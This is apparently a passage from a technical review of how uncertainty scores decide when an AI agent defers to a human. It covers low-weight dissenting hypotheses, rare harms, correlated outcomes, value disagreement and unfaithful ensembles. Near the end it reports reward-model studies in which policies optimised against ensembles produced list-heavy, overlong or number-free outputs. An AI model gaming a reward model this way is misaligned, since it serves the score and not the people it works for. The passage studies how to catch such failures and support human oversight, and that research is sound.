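Suppose the agent sees the new maze only on a map, which shows the exit on the left, but the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that its maps are mirror images. Going left has a 50% chance of being correct under "reach the green exit" and no chance under "go right", so the mutual information between goal and outcome is 0.31 bits. One more training maze would show the agent whether its maps are mirrored, but nothing about the goal. If they aren't mirrored, the goals conflict and the mutual information rises to 1 bit. If they are, the exit is really on the right and the mutual information falls to zero.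 On average, the extra maze therefore raises the mutual information from 0.31 to 0.5 bits.

The score rises because it covers only the goal. A score that also counted uncertainty about the map would start at 0.81 bits and fall to an average of 0.5. In general, if each hypothesis specifies everything that links the training data to the new outcome, more data can't raise mutual information on average. The two-region construction meets this condition, so its score stays flat. A score that averages over everything except the goal is the sensible choice for an agent that should ask only about goals, but it can rise as the agent learns.

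Young tested the effect with Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over curves. The two hypotheses were identical between −3 and 3, where all the training points lay. Outside that range, the curve's variations grew with distance under one hypothesis and stayed the same size under the other. At $x = 4$, mutual information rose with each increase in the number of training points, from 0.01154 nats with 2 points to 0.01446 with 32, averaged over ten random seeds with 2,000 datasets each. Before seeing any data, both hypotheses predict a value around zero, but once the data have fixed the curve near the edge of the range, the hypothesis with larger variations predicts a proportionally larger value. At $x = 8$, too far away for the training points to matter, mutual information stayed at 0.1155 nats.

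The increase at $x = 4$ is about 25%, but from a very low base, so few thresholds would be low enough for it to matter. The effect is much larger in the map example.

### Was "reducible" only ever meant in principle?

An obvious objection is that nobody holds the definition Young refutes. Hüllermeier and Waegeman write only that more information can reduce epistemic uncertainty "in principle", and they say that what counts as "reducible" depends on a fixed setting, which includes the distribution of the data. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) says a reduction is guaranteed only if unlimited data cover the input space well enough. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* refers to data from new regions, and points out that a chatbot's uncertainty can count as reducible as long as the chatbot can ask another question.

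Kendall and Gal also made an exception for unfamiliar inputs, and their results show why. They trained a network to label the parts of road scenes and measured its epistemic variance with an approximate method. Using four times as much training data lowered the variance on road scenes from 1.96 to 1.36 (in thousandths), but the variance on unfamiliar indoor scenes rose slightly, from 10.9 to 11.8. When the task was estimating distances, the extra data lowered the variance on unfamiliar scenes from 15.0 to 4.87. In real data, familiar and unfamiliar inputs usually have something in common, so more of the familiar data may help with the unfamiliar inputs in one task and not in another.

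Young replies that "in principle, by some data" already makes reducibility relative to a source, which is the point of the three-way division. If any source is allowed, the second definition becomes the first. Young also argues that researchers act on the stronger claim even if they would not defend it. Some validate an uncertainty measure by showing that it shrinks as the training set grows, and at least one popular method builds this shrinkage into its formula.

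The reply is convincing about validation, because a correct measure would fail that test in the left-exit maze, but it is less convincing about active learning, which Young also criticizes. BALD selects the high-scoring input itself for labeling, and in the left-exit maze that label would immediately settle the disagreement. BALD would fail only if its pool of candidate inputs contained no left-exit maze.

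The idea of relative reducibility is also older than Young's paper. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* defines reducible uncertainty as the expected fall in uncertainty under a stated policy for collecting data. In the limit of infinite data, the policy stops mattering only if the model is correctly specified and updates exactly, and the policy samples densely across the whole input space. Young adds the proof that the two common definitions contradict each other.

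### Mutual information as a forecast

If enough data would single out one hypothesis, mutual information is an estimate of how much the entropy of the averaged prediction will eventually fall. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* proves that this is the model's best estimate under squared error, but warns that it can still be poor.

For example, suppose an agent starts out thinking that every bias of a coin is equally plausible, and then sees one toss land heads. It now predicts heads with a probability of two thirds, which has an entropy of 0.92 bits. The mutual information is 0.20 bits, so the agent expects the entropy to eventually fall by that much. If the coin is actually fair, the entropy will instead rise by 0.08 bits, to 1 bit. In the paper's simulations, with coin tosses and normally distributed data, the error shrinks as the model sees more data and gets better at predicting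 the next observation.

BALD still works well for choosing training examples. It outperformed total entropy in the paper's active-learning comparisons, even though total entropy better estimated the long-run fall. The suggested explanation is that BALD better estimates how much the model will learn about its parameters from the next label, which matters more when a learner chooses one example at a time.

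Jain and Bates (2025), in *Frequentist Validity of Epistemic Uncertainty Estimators*, work out how fast mutual information falls when more data does help. With $n$ training examples, it is approximately

$$I \approx \frac{1}{2n}\sum_k \frac{\sigma_k^2}{p_k}$$

in nats, where $p_k$ is the true probability of label $k$ and $\sigma_k^2/n$ is the variance of the model's estimate of it. This is the variance approximation that Toure and Stephens use, with the variance now tied to the amount of data. That variance depends on the inverse of the Fisher information, which measures how much one training example reveals about the parameters. Doubling the data therefore halves the score. For a coin of any bias, the formula gives $1/(2n)$ nats, or 0.005 after 100 tosses. Because of the division by $p_k$, the score also depends on how noisy the data are.

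The result holds only if the training data identify a single correct setting of the parameters. In the maze example, ordinary training data have zero Fisher information about the goal, so the Fisher information matrix can't be inverted and the formula doesn't apply. Jain and Bates acknowledge that one would never expect deep networks to meet this condition.

Failing this condition can be harmless, though. Rügamer (2026) studies networks in which many settings of the weights produce the same function in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*. For instance, swapping two hidden neurons changes the weights but none of the predictions. Even unlimited data cannot determine the weights of such a network, but mutual information can still fall to zero because it depends only on the predictions. The maze goals are a problem because they lead to the same predictions on the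 training inputs but different ones on the new input.

### Ask about this case or collect more ordinary data?

When the trigger fires, the score doesn't indicate which kind of data would help. An example is the contrast between the earlier lock, which leaves the upper door open either 90% or 10% of the time, and a left-exit maze in which the outcome matches the goal 90% of the time.

| | Lock of unknown bias | Noisy left-exit maze |
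|---|---|---|
| Predictions of the two hypotheses | 90%, 10% | 90%, 10% |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Variance | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Zero-one regret | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Expected mutual information after one more two-door maze with this lock | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Expected mutual information after one more left-exit maze | 0.53 | 0.21 |

The second-order distributions are identical, so every score calculated from them is too. The agent can settle the disagreement about the lock by practising on more mazes of the usual kind. For the disagreement about the goal, it should ask a human about this maze, and the designers should add the answer to the training data so that it also helps in later left-exit mazes.

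A designer can tell the two cases apart by having the model simulate a few labels from each available source and calculating how much each source's labels would lower the score on average. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* recommends estimates like these, based on a limited number of new observations, in place of the infinite-data decomposition. These estimates rely on the model's own predictions about the new data, so they will be misleading if those predictions are wrong.

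Young also proposes a statistical test. If more ordinary data significantly lowers the score, ordinary data must be informative about the hypotheses. In simulations, the test detected informative data in all ten runs that had it and raised no false alarms in ten runs that didn't. If the score stays flat, the result is inconclusive, because the data may be informative but slow to help. The test also needs accurate values of mutual information, and Young shows that disagreement within an ensemble may not provide them.

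## When does an exact posterior fail to flag a real disagreement?

Suppose an agent computes its posterior exactly, so all its scores are accurate. It defers when mutual information exceeds 0.1 bits, and each question incurs a loss of 0.2. Its hypotheses can still disagree about something important while the score stays below the threshold. This can happen because the dissenting hypothesis has little weight or because the disputed harm is rare. It can also happen because the score compares only averages, covers one outcome at a time, or measures disagreement about the wrong variable.

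### A dissenting hypothesis with little weight

Suppose one hypothesis, with weight $\varepsilon$, contradicts all the others, which make identical predictions. The most the outcome can reveal is whether the dissenting hypothesis is true. The agent's uncertainty about that is the entropy of a coin with bias $\varepsilon$, so

$$I \le h(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon \log_2 \varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

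*On the Entropy of General Mixture Distributions* (Lee, 2026) proves in general that mutual information never exceeds the entropy of the hypotheses' weights, and equals it only if the outcome always reveals which hypothesis is true. Similarly, if the two sides assign probabilities $p$ and $q$ to left, the variance is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)(p-q)^2$, which is at most $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$.

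With a mutual information threshold of 0.1 bits, a dissenting hypothesis with a posterior weight below about 1.3% cannot trigger deferral on its own, even if it assigns zero probability to what the others predict.

The score is lower if the disagreement is only partial. Let $t$ be the difference between $p$ and $q$. The two predictions then share a part of size $1-t$, and outcomes from that part give no information about which hypothesis is true. This tightens the limit to $t\,h(\varepsilon)$. *The Differential Entropy of Mixtures* (2018) states this limit for two equally weighted distributions, where $h(\varepsilon)$ is 1 bit. For example, suppose a hypothesis with a weight of 99% assigns left a probability of 100%, and one with a weight of 1% assigns it 50%. The limit is then 0.040 bits, and the exact score is 0.035 bits.

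### Why more data may not raise the weight

Ordinary training mazes never change the odds between "go right" and "reach the green exit", so the agent keeps whatever odds it started with.

Even odds were an assumption, and a common alternative is a simplicity prior, which halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit in its shortest description. "Go right" specifies only a direction, while "reach the green exit" specifies an exit and a colour, so the designers' intended goal may be the more complex one. If its description is ten bits longer, the odds against it are 1,024 to 1 and its weight is 0.098%. Mutual information in the left-exit maze is then 0.011 bits, and it stays there after a million ordinary mazes. In Young's two-region construction, the score stayed at one bit only because the two possibilities began equally likely.

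The designer could lower the threshold to 0.011 bits, but the agent would then also ask whenever two equally weighted hypotheses gave probabilities for left that were further apart than about 44% and 56%.

The same thing happens in causal inference. *The relative value of interventional and observational samples* (2026) considers two causal structures that no amount of passive observation can tell apart. A Bayesian model's posterior odds converge to a constant that depends only on the priors, so they need not end up at 50/50 and can favour either structure.

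Data can sometimes shift the odds indirectly. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) reviews work by Poirier (1998) on parameters that the data don't directly inform. A model can still learn about such a parameter if the prior links it to one that the data do inform. Suppose the agent thinks designers who care about exits are 20 times as likely as other designers to paint them neatly. After it sees neat paint, the weight of "reach the green exit" rises from 0.098% to 1.9%. The score in the left-exit maze rises from 0.011 to 0.14 bits, which is enough to trigger a question. But once the agent knows how neatly these designers paint, it learns nothing more about the goal from seeing further exits.

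### Low weight and high stakes

A low weight on the dissenting hypothesis is often a good reason not to ask. If that weight is 1%, a wrong turn has a loss of 1 and asking has a loss of 0.2, then a correct answer would save the agent only 0.01 on average. This is less than the loss from asking, so by the regret theorem the agent should act without asking.

This defence assumes that the dissenting hypothesis doesn't predict an unusually large loss. Suppose that acting gains 1 under hypotheses with a total weight of 99% and loses 1,000 under one with a weight of 1%. The average result of acting is

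$$0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 1000 = -9.01$$

Mutual information is still only 0.081 bits, so the trigger doesn't fire. If the agent follows its most probable hypothesis, it acts and loses 9.01 on average. If it minimises expected loss, it does nothing and gets 0. Doing nothing is safe but wasteful, because a human who knew the true hypothesis would let the agent act 99% of the time. The human's answer is worth 0.99 to this agent, almost five times the loss from asking.

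A rule based on the expected loss from acting catches this case but misses the ten-bit dissenter. With a weight of 1 in 1,025 on the loss of 1,000, acting still gains 0.02 on average. The expected regret is 0.98, because the agent would avoid the large loss if it knew the dissenting hypothesis was true. An agent with a regret trigger would therefore ask the human, provided that the human knows the answer.

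The table shows how large the loss under the dissenting hypothesis must be for a question to be worth 0.2, if acting gains 1 under every other hypothesis.

| Extra bits in the dissenting hypothesis | Its weight | Highest possible mutual information (bits) | Loss at which asking is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.0% | 0.196 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 0.098% | 0.011 | 205 |
| 20 | 0.000095% | 0.00002 | about 210,000 |

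Epistemic variance also works here if the agent applies it to the payoff instead of a probability. The limit of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ no longer holds, because payoffs can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. With a 1% chance of losing 1,000, the variance is about 9,920. But it would still be about 9,880 if the dissenting hypothesis predicted a gain of 1,000. The agent should then act whichever hypothesis is true, so the question would be useless.

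So low weight does justify acting if the agent takes the losses into account and its weights are right. The second condition is less likely to hold, because the 0.098% comes from the language the designer used to measure description length, not from anything the agent learned in the mazes. A language with a short word for "green exit" could reverse the odds. This is the main argument for rules that make the agent keep considering low-weight hypotheses regardless of their exact weight.

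### Harms that rarely happen

Two hypotheses can have equal weights and still produce a tiny score if they disagree about a rare event. Suppose one gives an action no chance of causing harm and the other gives it a 1% chance. The mutual information is 0.005 bits and the variance is 0.000025.

The score is low because a single trial would probably reveal very little. The average chance of harm is 0.5%. If harm occurs, the agent learns that the second hypothesis is true and gains one bit of information. If it doesn't, the agent learns almost nothing, so the score is about 0.005 bits. In general, if the two chances of harm are 0 and a small number $q$, mutual information is about $q/2$ bits.

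This correctly measures how much the agent would learn from one trial, but the agent has to decide whether to run the trial at all. Suppose going ahead gains 1 and causing harm loses 1,000. Going ahead is worth 1 on average under the first hypothesis and −9 under the second. The agent's best choice without help is to stop, and knowing which hypothesis is true would be worth 0.5, more than twice the loss from asking.

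A low enough threshold would catch this, because low mutual information guarantees low regret when losses have a known range. But with a range of about 1,000, the threshold would have to be about a ten-millionth of a bit to guarantee that the agent asks whenever the regret exceeds 0.2. At that threshold, the agent would ask about nearly everything.

Separate scores for each label, like those of Toure and Stephens, let a designer set a much lower threshold for the dangerous label than for the rest. But that label's score is still only 0.0025 nats here, and it falls in proportion to $q$.

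Toure and Stephens also propose a score for confusion between safe and dangerous labels. It multiplies the scores of a safe label and a dangerous one, takes the square root, and counts the result only to the extent that hypotheses giving one label more probability give the other less. This score ignores disagreement between two safe labels, but the designer still has to decide how much confusion justifies asking a question.

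The disagreement becomes easier to see if the agent plans to repeat the action. Over 100 repetitions, the chance of at least one harm is 0 under the first hypothesis and 63% under the second. The mutual information between the hypotheses and the whole series of outcomes is 0.43 bits. This score passes 0.1 bits at 21 repetitions. A trigger that scores each action separately assigns 0.005 bits every time, so the agent could begin a long series without asking.

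### Equal averages, different risks

Variance can miss a disagreement between hypotheses that mutual information detects. Suppose an agent is considering a trade for a client and gives two hypotheses equal weight. Under one, the trade is certain to break even. Under the other, it is equally likely to gain or lose $100.

The epistemic variance is zero because the mean result is zero under both hypotheses. Mutual information is 1 bit, as in the earlier example of a maze that takes 25 steps under one hypothesis and either 15 or 35 under the other.

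If the client cares only about average profit, zero is the right score, but most clients care about more than that. Suppose a loss of $100 would also force the client to sell other assets at a further loss of $200, so the gamble is worth −$100 on average instead of zero. Suppose also that declining the trade has a fee of $10. Without help, the agent should decline and lose $10. If it knew which hypothesis was true, it would trade under the first and decline under the second. Its average loss would then be $5, so the answer is worth $5.

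Epistemic variance detects this conflict if the agent includes the forced sale in the calculation. The two averages are then $0 and −$100, and the variance is 2,500. The agent missed the conflict because it had measured disagreement about trading profit rather than about the client's final position.

Mutual information detects the conflict either way, but it doesn't depend on the amount at stake. If the gamble were for one cent instead of $100, mutual information would still be 1 bit, and an agent that used it would interrupt the client just as readily.

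### Outcomes that depend on each other

Suppose 100 copies of the agent enter 100 two-door mazes at the same time. Under one hypothesis, a separate coin toss sets each lock. Under the other, a single toss sets them all. Both hypotheses give each upper door a 50% chance of being open, so the mutual information, variance and zero-one regret are all zero on any one maze.

For two mazes together, the hypotheses make different predictions.

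| Which upper doors are open | Separate tosses | One toss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 25% | 50% | 37.5% |
| Only the first | 25% | 0% | 12.5% |
| Only the second | 25% | 0% | 12.5% |
| Neither | 25% | 50% | 37.5% |

The entropy of the last column is 1.81 bits. The two hypotheses have entropies of 2 bits and 1 bit, which average 1.5, so the mutual information is 0.31 bits. It reaches 0.83 bits for five mazes and 0.99 for ten.

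This matters if many failures at once are worse than the same number spread out. Suppose the operator can cope with at most 60 failures, and every copy takes the upper door. The chance of more than 60 failures is about 2% with separate tosses and 50% with one toss. Sending half the copies through each door would guarantee exactly 50 failures if one toss sets all the locks, and wouldn't change the risk if each lock has its own toss. If exceeding 60 failures has a loss of 100 and splitting the copies has a loss of 1, the operator should split them. Knowing how the locks work would be worth 0.5, because half the time the split is unnecessary.

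The failure is less serious if the agent enters the mazes one at a time and sees each result. It has no reason to ask in the first maze. But once it finds the upper door open, the next upper door has a 50% chance of being open under one hypothesis and a 100% chance under the other. The score for the second maze is 0.31 bits, so the agent asks. The problem remains when the agent commits to many decisions at once or receives feedback late.

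Young gives a more extreme example, with two events that together determine the hypothesis but separately carry no information about it. For instance, under one hypothesis, a bell might ring when the upper door is open, and under the other, when the lower door is open. Under both hypotheses, each door is equally likely to be the open one, and the bell is equally likely to ring or stay silent. The score is therefore zero for observing the door or the bell alone and one bit for observing both.

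### What joint predictions can detect

A joint prediction covers several outcomes together, and a marginal prediction covers a single outcome. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which this difference affects a decision. A service recommends two films to a user of unknown type and wants the user to enjoy at least one. One type of user is nearly certain to like film 1 and dislike film 2, and the other type is the reverse. The average chance that a user likes a given film is 50% for films 1 and 2 and 62% for films 3 and 4. A system that uses only marginal predictions therefore recommends films 3 and 4, and about 13% of users like neither. Recommending films 1 and 2 almost guarantees that the user likes one of them.

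They also prove that if payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and an approximate joint prediction has an expected Kullback–Leibler divergence of $d$ from the exact one, an agent that relies on the approximation loses at most $\sqrt{2d}$ in expected payoff. The prediction must cover all the outcomes the payoff depends on, so good predictions for single mazes don't guarantee a small loss when the payoff depends on 100 mazes together.

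*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) compares single and joint predictions from seven types of model trained on random classification problems. The models' average errors, measured by divergence from the true probabilities, were almost identical on single predictions, at 0.122 to 0.130, but ranged from 0.947 to 1.375 on ten predictions at a time. In a further task where the models had to choose actions, success was highly correlated with the quality of joint predictions but not significantly correlated with the quality of single ones.

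These examples are easier than the mazes with copied locks, however. Osband and colleagues compare a coin known to be fair with one that always lands on the same side, though nobody knows which. The averaged prediction is 50% for both, so it takes a joint prediction to tell them apart. But an agent that keeps its hypotheses separate can tell them apart by comparing what each hypothesis predicts for a single toss, just as it can tell the two-door maze from the left-exit maze. Similarly, a model that distinguishes the two types of user scores 1 bit on film 1.

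Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019) prove in *BatchBALD* that if outcomes are independent under each hypothesis, the mutual information for a group of outcomes can't exceed the sum of their separate scores. So if every separate score is zero, the joint score is zero too. Every separate score can be zero despite a conflict only if some hypothesis makes the outcomes depend on each other.

The designer can therefore fix the problem without a joint score by replacing "one toss sets all the locks" with two hypotheses, "all the upper doors are open" and "all the lower doors are open", each with a weight of 25%. Outcomes are now independent under every hypothesis, and the score for a single maze rises from 0 to 0.5 bits. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) cites the theorem behind this, by de Finetti. If the order of outcomes in an unlimited sequence doesn't affect their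 probability, there is always a hidden variable given which the outcomes are independent. But the new score also includes uncertainty about how the toss came out, which a human who knows only how the locks work can't resolve.

Joint predictions can also replace an explicit list of hypotheses. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, train a model on pairs of independent answers to the same question, such as labels from two human experts. The model predicts the second answer after seeing the first. If it already knew the true probabilities, the first answer wouldn't help it. Their measure of epistemic variance for an answer $y$ is

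$$p(y)\,\big[p(y \mid y) - p(y)\big]$$

where $p(y \mid y)$ is the probability of getting $y$ again after getting it once. This is 0 for the coin that is known to be fair and 0.25 for the coin that always lands on the same side.

For the locks, the formula gives 0.125, so it responds to a conflict that doesn't show up in the separate scores. But it assumes that the two answers are independent once the true probabilities are known. Suppose the agent knows exactly how the locks work, and the mechanism itself chooses at random each day between one toss and separate tosses. The averages in the table and the score of 0.125 would stay the same, although there would be no conflict between hypotheses. A joint prediction can't show whether the link between outcomes comes from the agent's ignorance or from the world itself.

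Separate scores can also exaggerate a conflict. If 100 copies of the agent enter left-exit mazes with the same two possible goals, each has a score of 1 bit. The joint score is also only 1 bit, because one answer about the goal settles all 100 cases. Agents that score their mazes separately will ask the same question 100 times. Kirsch and colleagues found a similar problem in active learning. After they added near-copies of every image to a set of handwritten digits, choosing ten images at a time by their separate scores worked worse than choosing at random. Choosing by the joint score avoided this problem.

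### Agreement on the label, disagreement on its value

The last failure can occur even if the agent considers every outcome together. Its hypotheses might predict the same outcomes but differ on whether those outcomes would be good.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, use the example of a retailer's customer service agent. A customer complains about a product, and the agent can refund the money at once, refuse, or ask for the product back for inspection. Suppose the agent is certain the product is faulty and has two equally likely hypotheses about the retailer's priorities.

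| Action | Value if the retailer puts goodwill first | Value if it insists on inspections | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund at once | 5 | −20 | −7.5 |
| Ask for the product back | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Mutual information and variance are both zero when the agent measures disagreement about whether the product is faulty, but they are 1 bit and 156 when it measures disagreement about the value of an immediate refund. Without help, the agent should ask for the product back. Knowing the retailer's priorities would gain it an extra 3 half the time, so a question about them is worth 1.5.

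Benavoli and colleagues model a robot that learns a person's utility function from their stated preferences, then decides whether to act, defer or do nothing. They show that the robot always remains under supervision with a perfectly rational person, but with a boundedly rational one it does so only if it models its uncertainty about their utility. A robot that uses a single best guess of the utility doesn't meet this condition, even if it predicts everything else well.

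A score based on predicted choices can also miss a real disagreement. Benavoli and colleagues point out that someone forced to choose between two options they can't compare may choose differently each time. An indifferent person might do the same. If these are the agent's two hypotheses about a person, both predict a 50/50 choice, so the score is zero. But the agent can safely pick for an indifferent person, while someone who finds the options incomparable may want to decide themselves.

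*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* recommends starting with the decision and then identifying the unknown quantity that determines its loss. This quantity can differ from what the training data record. In the retailer's case, it includes the retailer's priorities, even if the training data contain only reports of faulty products.

Although a score based on values measures the right thing, a score based on labels is easier to check. Someone can open the parcel and see whether the product was faulty, so a designer can test whether the agent's confidence in its predictions is justified. Nobody can observe the retailer's utility function directly, so the designer has to infer it from instructions and past choices, which may contain mistakes.

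### Which repair fits which failure

The designer can repair each example by changing the measure, the variable or the loss.

| Conflict | Score that misses it | Repair | Repaired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 1% dissenter predicts a loss of 1,000 | Mutual information: 0.081 bits | Expected regret with the actual losses | 0.99 |
| Harm has a chance of 0 or 1% | Mutual information: 0.005 bits | Expected regret with the actual losses | 0.5 |
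| A trade breaks even or gambles $100 | Variance of profit: 0 | Variance of the client's final position | 2,500 |
| Separate tosses or one toss for all locks | Mutual information for one maze: 0 | Mutual information for ten mazes together | 0.99 bits |
| The retailer wants goodwill or inspections | Mutual information about the fault: 0 | Expected regret over the value of each action | 1.5 |

Expected regret would detect all five conflicts if the agent calculated it for the whole plan, with the right losses. A designer who can estimate payoffs but doesn't want to compare every possible plan could instead use the epistemic variance of the proposed action's value. This would detect the first two conflicts and the retailer's, as well as the trade if the payoff included the forced sale. It would detect the conflict over the locks only if the agent treated all 100 mazes as one action. The agent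 would also ask some unnecessary questions, because variance is high even when the hypotheses disagree only about how good an action is.

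## What goes wrong when an ensemble stands in for the posterior?

Nobody can calculate the exact posterior of a large neural network. Designers instead produce a few networks, treat each one as a random draw from the posterior, and apply the usual formulas to their predictions. The resulting score can be badly wrong even though the formulas are correct.

### How networks supply the samples

The most common method is the deep ensemble, in which several copies of a network start training from different random weights and see the examples in different orders. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout switches off random units in the network, and if the designer leaves it on after training, each run on the same input gives a slightly different prediction. A Laplace approximation also needs only one trained network, and the designer draws new sets of weights from the Gaussian distribution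 centred on the trained weights. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) uses all three methods and treats ensemble members, dropout runs and Laplace draws as samples from the second-order distribution.

None of these methods guarantees a true posterior sample. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, point out that a deep ensemble doesn't provably converge to the posterior, however many members it has. Its members differ only because of random starting weights, random data order, and the number of different solutions training can reach. A hypothesis's share of the ensemble therefore depends on how often training finds it, which need not match its posterior weight. A Laplace approximation covers only hypotheses close to the one trained network, so if that network has learned to go right, all the draws may go right too.

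*Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) adds that ensembles usually capture only part of the relevant randomness. If every member trains on the same dataset, the ensemble shows how much the result depends on the training procedure, but not how much it depends on which examples the designers happened to collect.

### Too few draws

Even if ten draws come independently from the exact posterior, they all miss a hypothesis of posterior weight $w$ with probability $(1-w)^{10}$.

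| Weight of the dissenting hypothesis | Chance that ten draws all miss it | Draws needed for a 95% chance of including it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.098% (ten extra bits) | 99% | about 3,070 |

Few designers can afford to train 299 large networks, let alone 3,070.

Calculating expected regret with the actual losses, the repair that worked best for an exact posterior, also fails when the ensemble is missing a hypothesis. When a dissenting hypothesis with 1% probability predicted a loss of 1,000, the exact expected regret was 0.99, so the agent asked. If no member of the ensemble predicts that loss, the calculated regret is zero and the agent acts. This will happen with 90% of ten-member ensembles. Most of the others contain exactly one dissenting member, which gives the dissenting hypothesis a weight of 10% instead of 1%. In the left-exit maze, such an ensemble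 gives a mutual information of 0.47 bits, when the true figure is 0.081.

The misses are also correlated, because an agent normally uses the same ensemble for every input. If the ensemble lacks the dissenting hypothesis, the agent will overlook the conflict in every left-exit maze it enters.

### Training that removes the disagreement

Drawing more samples helps only if the samples are faithful. Young proves that for one class of networks, good training makes them unfaithful.

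These networks train on many small datasets and learn to predict the next label when given a whole dataset as input. Suppose the datasets are maze records from many teams of designers. Half the teams wanted their agent to reach the green exit, and half wanted it to go right. Each record contains only two-door mazes, which give no evidence about the goal, and the network has to predict whether left is correct in a left-exit maze. To match Young's experiment, suppose the label for the left-exit maze fits the team's goal only 90% of the time.

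Across all the teams, left is correct half the time. If the network gives left a probability of $q$, its average log loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln q - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-q)$$

This has a single minimum, at $q = 0.5$. With enough training, every member of the ensemble will approach that answer if it is flexible enough, whatever weights it starts from. Mutual information, variance and expected disagreement all change continuously with the members' predictions and equal zero when the predictions are identical, so their measured values shrink to zero for an ensemble of any size. The true mutual information between the goal and the label doesn't change, because it depends on the mazes and not on the training.

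By contrast, about half the members of a faithful posterior sample would give "left" a probability of 90%, and the rest would give it 10%. Eight such members would all give the same probability less than 1% of the time.

Young tested this with ensembles of eight small networks. The true mutual information was 0.3681 nats throughout. Averaged over ten repeats, the ensembles' estimate fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 nats after 3,000 times as much training. The early figure was no more meaningful than the late one, because it reflected only the networks' random starting weights.

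Each member has learned the averaged prediction, which is what log loss rewards. It is a good forecast because left is correct in half of these mazes, so the networks will pass any test of calibration. But a trigger based on the members' disagreement will now fire in neither the left-exit maze nor the two-door maze, while one based on total entropy will still fire in both.

Something similar may happen inside ordinary large networks. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, found that disagreement between networks shrinks as the networks get bigger, in models ranging from simple ones to large image classifiers. Kirsch proposes that a large network acts like an average of many smaller ones. If each member averages 16 independent sub-models, the variance between members is a sixteenth of the variance between sub-models. In support, Kirsch split large networks into diverse sub-models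 and recovered some of the lost disagreement.

### Disagreement that comes from the starting weights

Young's collapse theorem doesn't cover the usual deep ensemble, whose members all train on the same dataset. If that dataset contains only ordinary mazes, nothing in training makes the members converge on 50%, or on any other value, in a left-exit maze. Young analyses this case with a linear model that has more weights than training examples, and finds that the members' disagreement there depends on how the designer set their starting weights.

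A model with two weights shows why. It predicts the reward for a turn by adding $a$ if the green exit is on that side and $b$ if that side is the right. In every ordinary maze, the correct turn has both features and earns a reward of 1, so training has to make $a + b = 1$. Gradient descent, the standard training method, always changes the two weights by the same amount here, because the two features always occur together. The difference between them therefore stays at its random starting value, $a_0 - b_0$. In the left-exit maze, a left turn has only the exit feature, so the predicted reward is

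$$a = \frac{1 + (a_0 - b_0)}{2}$$

If the starting weights have a variance of $\alpha^2$, the predictions have a variance of $\alpha^2/2$ across the ensemble. This is 0.5 for $\alpha = 1$ and 0.005 for $\alpha = 0.1$, so making the starting weights ten times smaller produces a hundred times less disagreement from the same data.

In the general formula, $P x_\star$ is the part of the new input that is at right angles to all the training inputs:

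$$\text{ensemble variance} = \alpha^2 \lVert P x_\star \rVert^2, \qquad \text{posterior variance} = \tau^2 \lVert P x_\star \rVert^2$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of the weights under the prior. The ensemble's variance is wrong by a factor of $(\alpha/\tau)^2$, which can be arbitrarily large or small. In Young's simulations, with 60 weights, 20 examples and 256 members, the formula predicted the ensemble's variance with a median error of 1.9%. The variance was correct only when $\alpha$ equalled $\tau$.

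The same formula shows how to get a true posterior sample. The designer must draw the starting weights from the prior and anchor training so that it preserves those draws wherever the data don't determine the answer. In the linear model, this only requires setting $\alpha$ equal to $\tau$. It is much harder in a deep network, because designers normally choose starting weights that make training run smoothly, and few people could say which distribution over millions of weights expresses their beliefs about goals. Young places practical ensembles somewhere between the two theorems, with training removing some of their disagreement and some of the rest coming from the starting weights.

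### Ensembles that share a mistake

Members can also agree because they have all learned the same wrong thing. If quirks of the learning method lead one agent to prefer a yellow gem to a red line, ten agents trained by that method may all share the preference, in which case their disagreement will be zero.

Most evidence on shared mistakes comes from reward models that score text. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) built ensembles of reward models for summaries. All the members started from one pretrained language model, but each had its own random final layer and random selection of the data. Choosing training examples by the variance between members worked no better than choosing them at random. Gleave and Irving then generated labels from a known model so that they could measure each prediction's true error. The rank correlation between variance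 and error was about 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42. Gleave and Irving suspected that their shared starting point made the members too similar.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested that suspicion by pretraining five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed within each size. They turned each language model into five reward models. All 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on familiar data. But when two with different pretraining picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose differently more than half the time. Ensembles with varied pretraining also chose better summaries. At the largest size, their choice beat an ordinary summary 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 85.3% for single reward models.

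But varied pretraining didn't remove the shared mistakes. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models to maximise an ensemble's average score, about half of the answers in a dialogue task became lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original. In a task that rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble gave higher scores to outputs with these changes. Penalising disagreement by subtracting the members' standard deviation from their average score usually did no better than using the average alone.

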